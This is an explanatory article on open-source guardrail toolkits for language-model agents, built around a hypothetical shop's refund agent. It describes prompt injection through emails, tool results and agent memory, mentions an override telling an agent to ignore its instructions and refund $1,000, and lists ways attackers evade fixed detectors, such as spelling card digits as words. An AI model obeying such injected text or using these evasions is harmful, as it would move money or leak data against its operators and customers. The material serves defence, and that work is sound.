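# Open-source guardrail toolkits for AI applications, and whether builders use them

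## What a guardrail component is and where a builder installs it

In software built on a language model, a guardrail is a check outside the model that can block, change or flag the model's input, its output, or an action the software is about to take based on that output. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines it more formally as an algorithm that takes a set of objects, such as a prompt and the reply to it, and determines whether and how to act on them to reduce the risk they carry. This definition is broad enough to cover both ten lines of code that reject any refund above a fixed sum and a separate neural network with eight billion parameters that classifies every message.

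The model developer is the organisation that trains and releases the language model. The builder is the person or firm that makes an application on top of it, and does not have to train anything. Model developers train their models to refuse some requests, partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of sample replies steer further training. These refusals are part of the model, and a builder who rents the model over the internet cannot inspect or edit them. Most developers who sell access this way also put their own filters around the model, as François, Péran and colleagues (2025) note in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, the proceedings of a workshop held by Mozilla and Columbia University. Builders who download an open model have to find and install such filters themselves.

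None of this contains a particular shop's refund policy. The builder should write the policy into the model's instructions, but the model may not always follow it, and an attacker's text can target those instructions. *AgentTrust* (2026), a paper on intercepting the actions of AI agents, makes the usual case for adding a check outside the model, because such a check requires no retraining and catches mistakes that the trained model still makes.

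### One refund request and five places to check it

A hypothetical five-person firm sells kitchen equipment online. It rents a model and has connected it to the support inbox, the order database and the payment service, so that the software can read customer emails, look up orders and issue refunds. This software is an agent, meaning that the model chooses the next step and the application carries it out. The model communicates its choice by writing a tool call, a structured request that makes the application run a function. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* includes a diagram of a similar case, in which several filters stand between a refund function and a message telling the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000.

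A customer emails a firm to say that her £40 kettle arrived cracked and she wants a refund. A builder can install a check at five points between her email and the firm's reply.

1. The user input, which here is the email. A check at this point runs before the main model has read anything, so it can stop abusive content and crude attacks early and cheaply. It can also alter the text instead of rejecting it, for example by masking a card number that the customer has pasted in.
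2. The retrieved documents. The application searches the firm's files for the refund policy and any earlier correspondence, and adds the passages it finds to the model's prompt. A check can drop a passage in which somebody has planted an instruction, or remove another customer's address.
3. The proposed tool call. The model writes a request to refund order 5120, amount £40, to a certain card. No money has moved yet, because the application's own code still has to run the function. This is the place to stop an unauthorised refund, and also a malformed call, such as one with no order number.
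4. The tool result. Before proposing the refund the model will have looked up the order, and the database will have returned a record. That record includes a delivery note, a free-text field that anyone who places an order can fill in, so an injected instruction can arrive here as well. A check can also cut the record down to the fields that the model needs.
5. The final output, the reply to the customer. A check can catch leaked personal data, abusive language, a promise that the firm does not honour, or malformed output that would break the program that sends the email. It may do so even when an attack has already influenced the agent, as *Persona Guardrail* (2026) points out.

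An agent may call tools and receive results many times before it replies. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, a documentation page for its NeMo Guardrails toolkit, categorizes guardrails slightly differently. Its input, retrieval and output rails match the places above, but its execution rails cover both tool calls and their results, and its dialog rails steer a conversation across several turns, so they belong to no single point. NVIDIA adds that input and output rails are the most common. Those two cover most of what can go wrong with a chatbot that only talks, but they leave the kettle firm's payment function with no check of its own.

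*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, lists five things a check can verify before a tool call runs: the agent may use the tool, the user wanted the action, the arguments are well formed, sensitive values come from a trusted source, and the action breaks no policy. The source of these values is easy to overlook. In the kettle case, the card that receives the money should come from the order record, never from the email text.

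Published advice differs on where to put the check. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), which presents a guard for agents, puts it just before the final reply, because a long task can involve dozens or hundreds of tool calls in series and checking each one would add substantial overhead. Its guard also receives the earlier calls and results, so it judges more than the wording of the reply. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a page for builders, recommends putting validation next to the tool that creates the side effect. For refunds, OpenAI's advice is clearly better, because the payment service has already sent the money by the time the reply is ready, and a check at that point can hold back the email but not the refund. The overhead hardly matters either, since this agent makes two or three calls per customer and only one of them moves money. A single check at the end looks much more sensible for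 an agent that reads two hundred web pages and then writes a memo.

According to the same OpenAI page, input checks in OpenAI's software for building agents run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks run only for the agent that produces the final answer. If the kettle firm later splits its system into one agent that sorts emails and another that handles refunds, neither check covers what passes between them, a gap that a builder could easily miss. A check can either finish before the agent starts or run alongside it to save time. If the check on the email runs alongside the agent, the agent may call the refund function before the check finishes. OpenAI advises making the main agent wait for the check where starting it carries too much cost or risk.

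Besides allowing or refusing a tool call, a check can return corrective feedback. The rule-based checks in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent failures, can report that a required parameter is missing, for instance, and the agent then revises its plan and tries again. A check can also refer the call to a person. OpenAI's software pauses the run, records the pending call and resumes from the same state once somebody has approved or rejected it. OpenAI lists large refunds among the actions that should get this approval. This does not scale to every action, and Kim and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* that frequent requests tire people out and that users who lack the background to judge a risky action may approve it blindly. A firm of five might send refunds above £100 to a person and let the software handle the rest.

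Some of the best protection comes from limiting what an agent can do, rather than from a guardrail. If the firm gives its agent a payment credential that can only return money to the card that paid, a successful attack is worth far less. This is the principle of least privilege from ordinary computer security, which gives a component only the permissions its task requires. Kim and colleagues recommend it alongside layered checks, but note that layers can interfere with each other, as when a filter strips out safety instructions that a later guardrail relies on.

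### Fixed code, trained classifiers and the attacks they face

A deterministic check is a guardrail made of fixed code, such as a pattern, a list, a permission rule, or a schema (a description of the fields a piece of data must have). It returns the same result for the same input and state. For the kettle firm, the code might require that the order belongs to the sender, that nobody has already refunded it, and that the refund does not exceed the price paid. An attacker may well trick the model into proposing a £1,000 refund, but the code would reject it however the email was worded, because the customer paid only £40.

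Fixed code is poor at judging meaning. A list of banned words will block a customer who quotes a courier's insult, but allow a politely worded threat. Guard models, which are separate models trained to classify text or actions as allowed or not, handle paraphrase and context far better. They can still be wrong, because a guard model's verdict depends on what it has learned and what it is designed to detect. *AgentTrust* gives the example of using Llama Guard, Meta's classifier of harmful content, to check a command that deletes every file on a computer. The verdict will vary with the surrounding text and isn't based on the fact that the command can't be undone. A request for a £1,000 refund raises the same difficulty, since it contains no hate, violence or obscenity for a content classifier to detect.

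That request may be a prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is direct when it is in the user's own message, and indirect when it arrives in a document, a web page or a tool result, like the delivery note in the order record. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, counts jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, while IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* treats them as different techniques. IBM's distinction is more useful to a builder, because training a model against jailbreaks does little to protect the kettle firm's refunds. The agent is there to issue refunds, so a model has no general reason to refuse.

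Both the location and the wording of an injection matter. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a guardrail system for groups of agents, has one detector for injections in the user's turn and another for injections in tool results. A further detector checks whether the user's intent and the circumstances support an action that would change something. The sentence "please refund my order" is an ordinary request in an email but suspicious in a delivery note, so a detector that receives only the sentence cannot distinguish the two cases.

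### Recall, false positives and precision

Every check lets some harmful cases through and blocks some harmless ones. To illustrate with invented counts, suppose the kettle firm runs a guard model on all 1,000 emails it receives in a month, 20 of which contain an attack.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless emails | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

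Recall is the share of harmful cases that the guardrail catches, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it blocks, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of blocked cases that were harmful, here 16 of 65, or about 25%; the other 49 blocked emails came from customers who had done nothing wrong.

Precision depends heavily on how common attacks are, so a figure from a test can be misleading for a shop. If the same guard model receives 500 attacks and 500 harmless emails, with the same recall and false positive rate, it blocks 400 attacks and 25 harmless emails, and its precision is 94%.

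Builders can often trade one mistake for the other by moving a threshold. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, set out the arithmetic for a guard model that is itself a language model and answers with the word "safe" or "unsafe". The model gives each word a raw score, $z$, and a standard formula turns the two scores into a probability:

$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

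The guardrail blocks the text when $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ is at least as large as a threshold $\tau$ that the builder sets between 0 and 1. An odd delivery note with a probability of 0.4 gets through at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.3. Lowering the threshold catches more borderline attacks but usually also blocks more customers. The right setting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and a firm with a strict rule on the refund function can be lenient with its emails.

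### Frameworks, single models and bundles

Products called guardrails come in three kinds. One is the framework, which runs checks at set points in an application and acts on the results. Guardrails AI and NeMo Guardrails are frameworks. According to Dong and colleagues, Guardrails AI tests a model's output against a specification and can prompt the model again if the output fails, while builders using NeMo Guardrails program the permitted course of a conversation in a special language, Colang. What a framework catches depends on which checks the builder turns on.

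Llama Guard and Prompt Guard, both from Meta, are guard models that each make one kind of judgement. Llama Guard assigns messages to categories of harmful content, and Prompt Guard looks for jailbreaks and injected instructions. Each model only returns a label or a score, so the builder's code has to call it at the right point, read the result and stop the message or the refund. A framework such as Guardrails AI can handle these steps, and Dong and colleagues mention builders adding classifier models to it for tasks such as detecting toxic text.

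LlamaFirewall, also from Meta, bundles guard models with the software that runs them. Wang and Li, who promote a competing bundle, describe LlamaFirewall as combining a small, fast classifier (Prompt Guard 2) with a larger language model that reasons about meaning.

Comparisons that ignore these differences are hard to interpret. Dong and colleagues themselves tick both Llama Guard and NeMo Guardrails for toxicity in the same table. But Llama Guard is a trained model that checks for toxicity whenever code calls it, while NeMo Guardrails lets the builder configure a check, which works only as well as the model or rule behind it.

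## Guardrails AI: checking model output with validators

Guardrails AI is an open-source Python library, from a company of the same name, that checks the text going into and coming out of a language model. Each check is done by a validator, a piece of code that receives a value and returns a pass or a fail. Builders group validators in an object called a guard and send the model's input or output through it. There is also a JavaScript version, but Guardrails AI says it runs the Python library underneath, so builders who use it need Python as well.

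The example validator in Guardrails AI's *Validator OnFail Actions* is about a dozen lines long and searches a text for two swear words. When it finds one, it returns a failure with an error message and a "fix value", which is the text with the swear words deleted. The builder sets a failure action for each validator, such as raising an error or asking the model again, and the library, rather than the validator, carries it out.

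### One refund through the guard

The payment code at the kettle firm can only use output in a fixed format, so the builder starts with a schema. The library accepts schemas written with Pydantic, a common Python tool for declaring the fields of a piece of data and their types, and lets the builder attach validators to single fields. In outline, the refund schema might look like this:

```python
class Refund(BaseModel):
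    order_id: str
    amount: float = Field(validators=[ValidRange(min=0.01, max=100, on_fail="reask")])
    reply: str = Field(validators=[NoCardNumber(on_fail="fix")])
```

The amount, in pounds, must be between 0.01 and 100, because the firm has a person handle larger refunds. The range check is ready-made, but the builder would probably have to write `NoCardNumber`, because the library's pattern check passes text that matches the pattern, and here a match should fail. If the model supports function calling, the mechanism behind tool calls, the library uses it to get output in this format. Otherwise, it adds the schema to the prompt.

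Suppose that on the first call, the model proposes the refund for the £40 kettle in pence instead of pounds, as 4000. The output has the right fields and types, but the range validator fails it and returns an error message. The library calls the model again with a new prompt that includes this message. The model now proposes 40, which passes. But its new reply to the customer repeats the full card number that she pasted into her email. The card validator fails the reply, and the library replaces it with the validator's fix value, a version with the digits masked. This takes no further model call, so the firm pays for two calls instead of the one that a correct first answer would have needed.

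The `num_reasks` setting limits retries. If 5% of first outputs fail and the builder allows one retry, the firm averages 1.05 calls per refund, but an affected customer waits about twice as long. Validators that call a language model add more calls. If the firm added a validator that used a model to check whether the output is relevant, a refund that needed one retry would take four calls, two to write the drafts and two to check them. According to Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation*, the library also retries automatically after timeouts, rate limits and several other errors, with pauses that grow to sixty seconds.

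A retry can satisfy the validator without giving the user what they asked for. Guardrails AI's *Use on_fail actions* includes an example that prompts GPT-4o mini to make up a person and an email address, while a validator forbids personal data. After one retry, the output has placeholder tags where the name and email address should be. Retries also work better against accidental errors than against attacks. If an injected instruction has led the model to propose £1,000, the library sends the same model an error message that may well reveal the limit, and the model can then propose an amount within it, such as £100.

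The library has seven built-in failure actions, and a builder can also supply a custom function. This is what each built-in action would do with the refund of 4000:

| Action | Result | Works while text is streaming |
|---|---|---|
| `noop` (the default) | Records the failure and passes 4000 on unchanged | Yes |
| `exception` | Raises an error, which the builder's code has to handle | Yes |
| `reask` | Calls the model again with the error message | No |
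| `fix` | Replaces 4000 with the validator's own correction, if it has one | No |
| `filter` | Drops the amount and returns the other fields | No |
| `refrain` | Returns nothing | No |
| `fix_reask` | Applies the correction, checks again, and calls the model if the check still fails | No |

The default is risky because a builder who attaches the range validator and forgets to choose an action will have the failure logged, but 4000 will still reach the payment code. `fix` is little better for payments. If the validator changes the amount to the nearest permitted number, the customer receives £100 for a £40 kettle. `fix` is much safer for masking digits in an email. Guardrails AI recommends moving from retries and fixes to exceptions as an application grows more complex, because the builder's code can then respond differently to different failures. For refunds, exceptions seem right from the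 start, since they can stop the payment and put the case in somebody's queue.

Even with the right action, a fixed cap of £100 permits a £90 refund on a £40 kettle. The builder can compare the refund with the price paid by passing the order record to a custom validator, which accepts extra data alongside the value, or by putting the rule in the refund function.

### Plain code and trained models in one library

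PyPI, the public index of Python packages, lists 76 projects under the company's account, most of them validators. Many validators are plain code that checks whether a number is in a range, or whether a text is valid JSON (a standard data format), a single line, or exactly two words long. Others call a trained model, such as a toxicity classifier built on BERT (a small, older language model), Llama Guard, or a general language model that grades a reply against the builder's criteria.

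A validator's package name is a poor guide to how it works. `detect-prompt-injection` relies on a library called Rebuff, while `prompt-injection-detector` gets a score from a second language model. The catalog is also uneven in other ways. One validator checks for negative statements about a company called Sky Electric, and `responsiveness-check` has the same one-line description as `politeness-check`. Builders should read a validator's code before relying on it.

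The guard treats all of these alike, since each returns a pass or a fail, but the results mean different things. A pass from the range validator means that the number is in the range, while a pass from a toxicity validator may mean only that a classifier's score stayed below a threshold the builder set, which is 0.5 in the example on the library's package page, Guardrails AI's *guardrails-ai*. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) write in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* that the protection such frameworks give depends on each validator, that many validators are themselves learned and error-prone, and that stacking them adds delay.

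Some validator models take tens of seconds to run on an ordinary processor but milliseconds on a graphics processor, according to Guardrails AI's *Remote validation inference*. A half-minute delay is acceptable for a shop answering email, but a customer in a live chat would probably give up.

### What fixed patterns catch and miss

Fixed code is also fast, and it can report exactly why a text failed. An example on the library's package page checks phone numbers against a pattern. The number 123-456-7890 passes, 1234-789-0000 fails, and the error message prints the required pattern. The builder can then reproduce the failure and edit the pattern. The kettle firm would have to edit it, because it describes American numbers and rejects a London one such as 020 7946 0958.

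The swear-word validator, which Guardrails AI calls trivial, has similar faults. It searches for "damn" in lower case, so "Damn you!" passes. "A damning review" fails, and `fix` turns it into "A ing review". Better matching would correct both faults, and the library has a banned-word validator that also catches variant spellings.

Pattern matching can fail even on strings whose meaning doesn't matter. Agent Memory Guard, a separate open-source tool from the security non-profit OWASP, screens what an agent writes to and reads from its memory, the notes and conversation history it keeps between sessions. An attacker who plants an instruction there can influence the agent long after the original message. The tool uses fixed detectors for injection phrases, leaked secrets, changes to protected entries and abnormal size, and a policy file determines whether it allows, redacts, quarantines or blocks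 what they find.

Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (June 2026) reports the project's own test on 40 attacks and 15 harmless entries. The detectors caught 37 of the attacks, a recall of 92.5%, and raised no false alarms. The median check took 59 microseconds, so a single processor could run roughly 17,000 checks a second.

Two of the three misses were API tokens, the passwords that programs use to access a service. The detector matches only GitHub tokens with exactly 36 characters after the opening `ghp_` and Google keys with exactly 35 after the `AIza`. The tokens it missed, which a person would recognize at a glance, had 37 and 38. Vaishnavi Gudur, who created and leads the project, confirmed that the fixed lengths were the cause. The lengths are deliberately fixed because a looser pattern would flag more strings of random letters and digits, but they go out of date whenever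 a provider lengthens its tokens. The third miss was a 58,913-byte block of data, just under the tool's limit of 64 kilobytes. In real use, a second rule that flags any entry that has grown tenfold would catch it, but the test starts each case with an empty memory, so that rule has nothing to compare.

This is a very small test, and the project that wrote the detectors also wrote the test, choosing the 40 attacks by hand. The published scores by category imply that only 12 of them were leaked secrets and 5 were abnormal sizes, so one more missed secret would have cut the score for leaks from 83% to 75%. The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence still. A detector that wrongly flags 18% of harmless entries would clear 15 in a row about one time in twenty:

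$$(1 - 0.18)^{15} \approx 0.05$$

At a rate of 18%, 176 of the kettle firm's 980 harmless customer emails would be blocked each month. The true rate may well be far lower, but 15 cases are too few to establish that.

The project had also not yet tested the tool against attackers who have read its public rules. Such an attacker could encode a token in another alphabet, split it into pieces, or replace some letters with look-alikes from another script. Gudur describes the rule-based detectors as a first layer and plans to add looser patterns, a way for teams to add private detectors, and later a trained model for anomalies. The protection of designated memory entries is stronger because knowing how it works doesn't help an attacker. Its rule depends on which entry a program tries to change, and a stored fingerprint of the original exposes any alteration.

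The two checks on the kettle firm's refund differ in the same way. A customer who knows the cap is £100 still can't get a £1,000 refund past it. But an attacker who wants somebody else's card number, and knows the guard looks for sixteen digits, can ask the agent to spell them out as words. Fixed code works best when it measures exactly what the builder cares about, such as a sum of money. When it measures a typical sign of the harm, such as the usual shape of a card number, an attacker can often do the same harm without showing that sign.

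Even a perfect check of an output's form doesn't show whether its content is true. An output with a real order number and an amount of 40 passes every validator whether or not the kettle was cracked. Ramnauth and colleagues observe that format constraints mostly ensure correct syntax, and that frameworks of this kind usually check inputs and outputs individually rather than the interaction as a whole. If the agent refunds the same £40 order three times, each output passes.

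### Release, license and hosted services

Guardrails AI, the company that owns the library, also publishes software for another product, Snowglobe. The latest release in the company's migration guide is 0.11.0. It came after 0.10.2, which the security company Snyk dates to June 4, 2026, on its page for the package, *guardrails-ai*. Snyk lists the license as Apache 2.0, which lets firms use and modify the code commercially without paying.

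The library used to depend on the company's servers. Builders needed a key to install validators from a private registry, and in July 2024 Guardrails AI (2024) began running the models behind its most popular validators free of charge as a preview. Guardrails AI's *Migrating to 0.11.0* set August 6, 2026 as the final cutoff for both services. Validators are now ordinary public packages that need no key, and their models run on the builder's own machine or on a server that the builder maintains. Builders therefore no longer depend on one company, but a small firm that used the free servers must pay for its own hardware or accept slow checks. Some validators, such as the one that checks postal addresses through Google Maps, still need an outside service.

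Installing the library and its validators has carried security risks. On May 11, 2026, an attacker published a malicious version, 0.10.1, on PyPI. Researchers spotted it within about two hours and PyPI quarantined the project, according to *CVE-2026-45758 Detail*, an entry in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. The company found no evidence that user data had left through its own systems. A separate flaw in the old registry let anyone able to publish a malicious validator there run code on the machine of a builder who installed it, according to *PYSEC-2026-347*, an entry in OSV, an open database of software flaws. OSV lists versions up to 0.6.7 as affected, while Snyk marks every version as open to code injection, probably because of the same flaw.

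The move to public packages ends that installation route, but the malicious version 0.10.1 appeared on PyPI. According to NVD's entry, anyone who installed that version should replace every credential accessible from the machine. At the kettle firm, those could include the key to the payment service.

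## NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails: programming what a conversation may do

The validators in Guardrails AI mostly check one output at a time. NeMo Guardrails, an open-source Python toolkit from the chipmaker NVIDIA, also keeps a history of the conversation, so a builder can write rules about the order of events, such as that the agent must look up a purchase before it discusses a refund. As Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues explain in *NeMo Guardrails* (2023), a program called the runtime passes messages between the user and the model and applies the builder's rules, or rails. The builder can switch models and keep the same rails.

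The 2023 paper describes two main categories of rails: topical rails, which control the conversation, and execution rails, which run the builder's Python functions. The current documentation lists five types. The table below shows when each type runs, according to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration*, and how the kettle firm might use it.

| Rail | When it runs | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Input | When a new user message arrives | Mask a card number in the customer's email |
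| Dialog | Once the runtime has a canonical form, a short phrase for what the message means | Start the refund procedure |
| Retrieval | After the application has searched its documents | Drop a passage that contains a planted instruction |
| Execution | Before and after the runtime runs an action | Compare the refund with the price paid |
| Output | When there is new text for the user | Block a promise that the firm does not honor |

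### From an email to a flow

Builders write dialog rails in Colang, a small language that mixes English phrases with syntax borrowed from Python. The builder lists a few example sentences under each canonical form, such as "ask for refund". A flow is a sequence of canonical forms and the steps the application should take when they occur. The agent's replies have canonical forms too, such as "confirm refund", and the builder can attach fixed wording to them.

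The runtime converts the examples and flows into vectors and stores them in a database. Vectors are lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings. A customer might then write that her kettle came with a crack in it and she would like her money back.

1. The runtime finds the example sentences closest in meaning to hers. It puts them in a prompt, together with general instructions, a sample conversation and the conversation so far. The model completes the prompt with a canonical form, here "ask for refund".
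2. The runtime looks for a flow that covers this form. If there is one, the flow determines the next step and the model has no say in it. If there is none, the runtime gives the model the most similar flows as examples, and the model makes up a next step.
3. If the next step is a reply with fixed wording, the runtime sends that wording, according to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*. Otherwise the model writes the reply, again with similar examples in its prompt.

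Older chatbot systems choose the user's intent from a closed list, but NeMo Guardrails lets the model write a phrase that isn't on the builder's list, such as "report damaged kettle". The agent can then respond sensibly to requests that nobody planned for, but the refund flow may not start. A builder can reduce such misses by letting the runtime accept a canonical form that is close enough in meaning instead of requiring an exact match. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) says that the toolkit's effectiveness also depends closely on the similarity search. If the search returns only examples about late deliveries, they give the model little help in classifying a message about a cracked kettle.

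### A refund rail and its model calls

In plain English, a rail for the kettle firm could go like this. When a customer asks for a refund, look up the order. If the order belongs to somebody else, has already been refunded, or cost more than £100, send the fixed reply saying that a colleague will take over, and stop. Otherwise, refund the price paid to the card used for the purchase, and write a confirmation.

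The firm would need example sentences for "ask for refund", a short flow in Colang, and two Python functions, one to check the order and one to pay. In a flow, `execute` runs a function and `if` chooses what happens next. The model only recognizes the request and writes the confirmation. Someone who demands £1,000 by email can at most start the flow, because the Python code takes the amount from the order record. This protection works only if the model has no other way to call the payment function.

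Rebedea and colleagues put the latency and cost of a reply at about three times those of a plain model call, because the three steps run one after another. Many replies need fewer calls:

| Case | Model calls |
|---|---|
| No toolkit | 1 |
| A flow matches and the reply is fixed | 1 |
| A flow matches and the model writes the reply | 2 |
| No flow matches | 3 |
| No flow matches, and a model also checks the input and the output | 5 |

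If every call took one second, the customer with the cracked kettle would wait two seconds for her confirmation instead of one, or four if a model also checked her email and the reply. In practice, the calls would take different amounts of time, since a canonical form is only a few words long but the prompt that produces it is full of examples.

Two settings reduce the number of calls. One merges the three steps into a single call, and the other picks the canonical form by similarity search alone. Both are off in the sample configuration in NVIDIA's documentation. They probably reduce accuracy somewhat, because Rebedea and colleagues found that each of the three steps improved performance.

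### The 2023 tests

Rebedea and colleagues tested dialog rails on models that have long since been replaced, but their comparison of set-ups is still useful. They turned a collection of banking customers' messages into a Colang application with 77 intents and tried it on 231 messages. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo produced the exact canonical form they expected for 38% of the messages, and a close enough one for 73%. An older model, text-davinci-003, was exactly right 77% of the time with all the example sentences in the database, but only 50% with one example per intent. The researchers recommend at least three examples per intent. Today's models very likely do better, but a message with the wrong canonical form will still bypass the flow that the builder wrote for it.

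The 2023 toolkit moderated content by asking a general language model a yes-or-no question, such as whether a reply was legal, ethical and harmless, instead of using a dedicated guard model. It was tested on 100 harmful requests and 100 helpful ones. With checks on both input and output, text-davinci-003 went from blocking 24% of the harmful requests to 97%, but also blocked 5% of the helpful ones. The better-trained gpt-3.5-turbo already refused 93% of the harmful requests without the checks and blocked about 99% with them. Rebedea and colleagues themselves advise against using the toolkit as the only protection, especially for safety.

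### Guard models and NVIDIA's packaged service

NVIDIA now supplies the dedicated models promised in the paper for some of these checks. Its Nemotron models cover content safety, topic control and jailbreak detection. A rail can also call Llama Guard or a Guardrails AI validator. Builders can still use a general model as the judge, through the toolkit's self-check rails, and write its policy in ordinary English.

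*Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails*, the documentation for the version that the software company Red Hat distributes, sorts the available rails by what they need to run. Pattern matching and Presidio, a Microsoft tool that finds personal data, run without a language model or a network connection. Self-check and content-safety rails need a model, and GLiNER, another detector of personal data, needs its own server.

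NVIDIA also packages the toolkit as a microservice, a ready-made server program that several applications can share. It adds technical support and saves builders from having to turn the open Python library into a service themselves. NVIDIA offers it free for research, development and testing, which suggests that production use costs money. The open library has the latest features and the source code.

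NVIDIA claims that up to five rails running in parallel on graphics processors add only about half a second. That is plausible, because parallel checks take as long as the slowest one, whereas five half-second checks in a row would take two and a half seconds. Its claim about better compliance with policies deserves less weight, because NVIDIA is measuring its own product and puts the improvement at 1.4 times in one place on the page and 1.5 times in another. A builder can get more relevant numbers from the toolkit's evaluation command, which NVIDIA says reports compliance rates, model calls, tokens and delay for the builder's own configuration. A language model judges the compliance, so somebody should read a sample of its verdicts.

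### Tool calls

In the refund rail above, the flow controls when to pay, but in most current agents the model controls such actions. The toolkit has been slow and uneven in adapting to this. NVIDIA's *Tools Integration with the NeMo Guardrails Library* says tool calling has been supported since version 0.17.0 and warns that input rails do not check tool results. In its demonstration, a customer lookup returns "BOMB ME" as the customer's ID, and with only input rails the phrase typically ends up in the reply. When an output rail is added, the user gets a refusal instead.

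NeMo Guardrails has a component that runs rails before and after every model call in agents built with LangChain, a popular library for connecting models to tools. NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware* states that these rails read only the text of a message, not the arguments of a tool call, which are in a separate field. A proposed refund of £1,000 would therefore go through unchecked, and so would an instruction planted in the delivery note. NVIDIA recommends an output rail on the final reply, but it would run only after the refund had been made.

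With that remedy, though, a self-check rail may block a message that only calls a tool, because such messages often have no text. NVIDIA's workaround is to turn output rails off, which it acknowledges also removes protection against bad tool results. Self-check rails also multiply model calls. If the kettle agent calls its model three times, to look up the order, propose the refund and write the reply, rails on input and output add six calls, for a total of nine. The input rail may check the same email three times without ever checking the order record.

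A newer engine, IORails, does inspect tool calls. According to NVIDIA's *Tool Calling*, it blocks any call to a tool that the builder hasn't declared, and any call whose arguments don't fit the tool's schema. These checks are deterministic and need no extra model calls. If a check hits an error, the engine blocks the request. The kettle firm could set a maximum of £100 in the schema. The engine also checks that each tool result belongs to an earlier call, but it doesn't check whether the result's text is harmful, so the delivery note still reaches the model.

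IORails is experimental, and builders have to turn it on. It is also easy to turn off by accident. If a builder misspells the name of a tool rail, the toolkit falls back to its older engine and skips the tool checks, logging only a warning. The `require_iorails` setting makes the program stop with an error instead, and is worth turning on for anyone who uses the engine.

A schema can't compare a refund with the price paid, but builders can do that with an execution rail on the older engine. *Execution Guardrails for LLMs*, from the security company Rubrik's Zero Labs, gives an example that runs ordinary Python rules before each tool call. The set-up takes four files: a configuration file, a Colang file that calls the rules, the rules themselves, and the agent's code with a checkpoint added. Combining this with IORails looks impossible for now, because the new engine accepts only its own two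 tool rails, and a custom one would trigger the silent fallback.

### Red Hat's proxy for a LangGraph agent

A builder who doesn't want to edit a working agent's code can put the rails in a proxy, as Etikala (2026) does in *Add NeMo Guardrails to a LangGraph agent on OpenShift AI*. OpenShift AI is Red Hat's platform for running models on a cluster, a group of servers managed as one. Etikala's agent is a customer service assistant for a bank, built with LangGraph, a library for agents that work through a graph of steps. Etikala writes that without guardrails, such an agent might explain how to commit check fraud or help the user bake a chocolate cake. NVIDIA's *LangGraph Integration* describes the alternative of wrapping the graph's steps in rails inside the agent's own code.

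To repeat the proxy set-up with Red Hat's documentation, a builder needs:

- an OpenShift AI cluster with its TrustyAI component switched on, and permission to create service accounts, secrets and the guardrails service on it;
- a model running on the cluster, or an outside model and its key, and possibly a second, smaller model to act as judge;
- the guardrails server, which runs as a separate service and needs a token to reach a model on the cluster (the token in Red Hat's example expires after two weeks);
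- a configuration file that lists the rails, and a Colang file, which can be empty if all the rails are built in;
- a file of prompts for self-check rails, and Python code for any rule specific to the business.

The builder also has to know how to administer a cluster, write search patterns, and word a policy so that a model applies it consistently. Geada (2026), in *Deploy NeMo Guardrails on Red Hat OpenShift AI*, covers the cluster only in the last part of a three-part series that starts with a configuration on a local machine. That order makes sense for a small firm, which can stop before the cluster and run the Python package inside its own application.

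A proxy between the customer and the agent can check the email and the reply but no tool calls. A proxy between the agent and the model handles every model request, but Red Hat warns that the toolkit's chat service is not a transparent proxy and may change or drop parts of a request or response. For tool calling, Red Hat advises sending requests to the model and to a separate checking service as two steps. This means changing the agent's code after all, unless another program handles those steps. Anyone who puts the chat service in front of a model should first test that tool calls come through intact.

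A proxy on the model's traffic also does not cover what the agent does next, as the software company Traefik Labs points out in Help Net Security's *Traefik Triple Gate gains parallel safety pipelines, failover routing* (2026). Traefik sells a product that covers both, but the point is correct. Red Hat is working on the same gap and can connect the rails to a gateway that carries tool calls from all of a firm's agents, so that each agent doesn't need its own checks. This feature is still a preview, and Red Hat does not recommend it for production. NeMo Guardrails was also a preview in an earlier Red Hat release, and Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with FMS Guardrails* now directs customers to it in place of an older service.

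The sample configurations aren't suitable for use unchanged. Red Hat's quickstart blocks any message that contains a person's name, an email address or a phone number, and in one of its own tests it blocks "My name is John Smith". At the kettle firm, this would block nearly every customer who signs an email. The library also has a rail that masks personal data, which would suit a shop better. The quickstart's word list would still need editing, because it blocks anyone who mentions a password.

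### Whether Colang is worth learning

Rebedea and colleagues concede that learning a new language isn't easy. They designed Colang so that people who know Python would feel confident after a few examples, but they did not test this on builders. NVIDIA's documentation now covers two versions, Colang 1.0 and 2.0. IORails works only with 1.0, so builders who choose 2.0 can't use the tool-call checks in IORails.

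Most builders can avoid Colang, since the built-in versions of the common input and output rails don't require it. Even Red Hat's example of a custom rule, which limits messages to 100 words, uses only about ten lines of Colang to choose the response, and a Python function counts the words.

Colang is most useful for conversations that must follow a set order over many turns. A bank's assistant might have to confirm the customer's identity, read out the terms and obtain consent before it opens an account. A Colang flow sets out that order in phrases a compliance officer could read. A central server also makes sense in such cases. SCC DigitalHub's *Protecting LLMs with NeMo Guardrails* recommends one when several applications share a model or the owner needs guaranteed central control.

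The kettle firm has one agent and one dangerous function. Its refund rules fit in a few lines of Python inside that function, so they apply however the model classifies the email. This requires no extra model call, and the firm doesn't have to maintain code in a second language.

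## Llama Guard and later open content classifiers

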